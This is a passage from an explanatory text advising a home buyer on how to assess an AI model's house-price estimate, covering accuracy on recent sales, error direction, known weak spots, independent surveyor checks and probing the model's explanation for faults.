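The best evidence for the $310,000 price would be the model's accuracy on recent sales of similar homes. Suppose the buyer finds 40 such sales from after the developer finished training the model, and the model's price was within 10% of the sale price for 36 of them. That is 90%, but with so few sales the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Limiting the comparison to more similar homes would make the evidence more relevant but leave fewer sales. If the buyer found only ten, with nine priced within 10%, the range would widen to between 60% and 98%.

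The buyer should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size. The formula that starts $90,000 too high would overprice nearly every house on the list, and so would a sound formula if house prices had since fallen.

Users also benefit from knowing where the model tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well an AI performs on particular kinds of cases, such as images with low exposure. A developer could warn that the model overprices small apartments with several bathrooms, or that it was trained on few sales more than 60 km from the city. A good overall record gives a buyer little reason to trust the model's estimate for one of these homes.

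A competent surveyor can check the model's price independently, ideally by valuing the house before seeing that price. Someone who has already read "$310,000" and a list of good reasons for it is likely to settle on a similar figure. The surveyor's fee should not depend on the sale or on agreeing with the model. A second website is a poorer check if its model learned from the same sales, since the two models may well make the same mistakes.

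The explanation is most useful if the buyer uses it to look for faults. The buyer can ask what kind of house would make the formula give a silly answer, and whether this house is like that, instead of asking whether it is reasonable that nearness to the city adds value. If the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, the buyer should look up what small homes with three bathrooms have sold for. If it uses distance, the buyer can compare two houses equally far from the city, one beside a station and the other an hour's drive away, and see whether the model prices them alike. The buyer should also check any odd line in the explanation against recent sales, which can show whether it is a mistake or reflects something about the local market that the buyer did not know.
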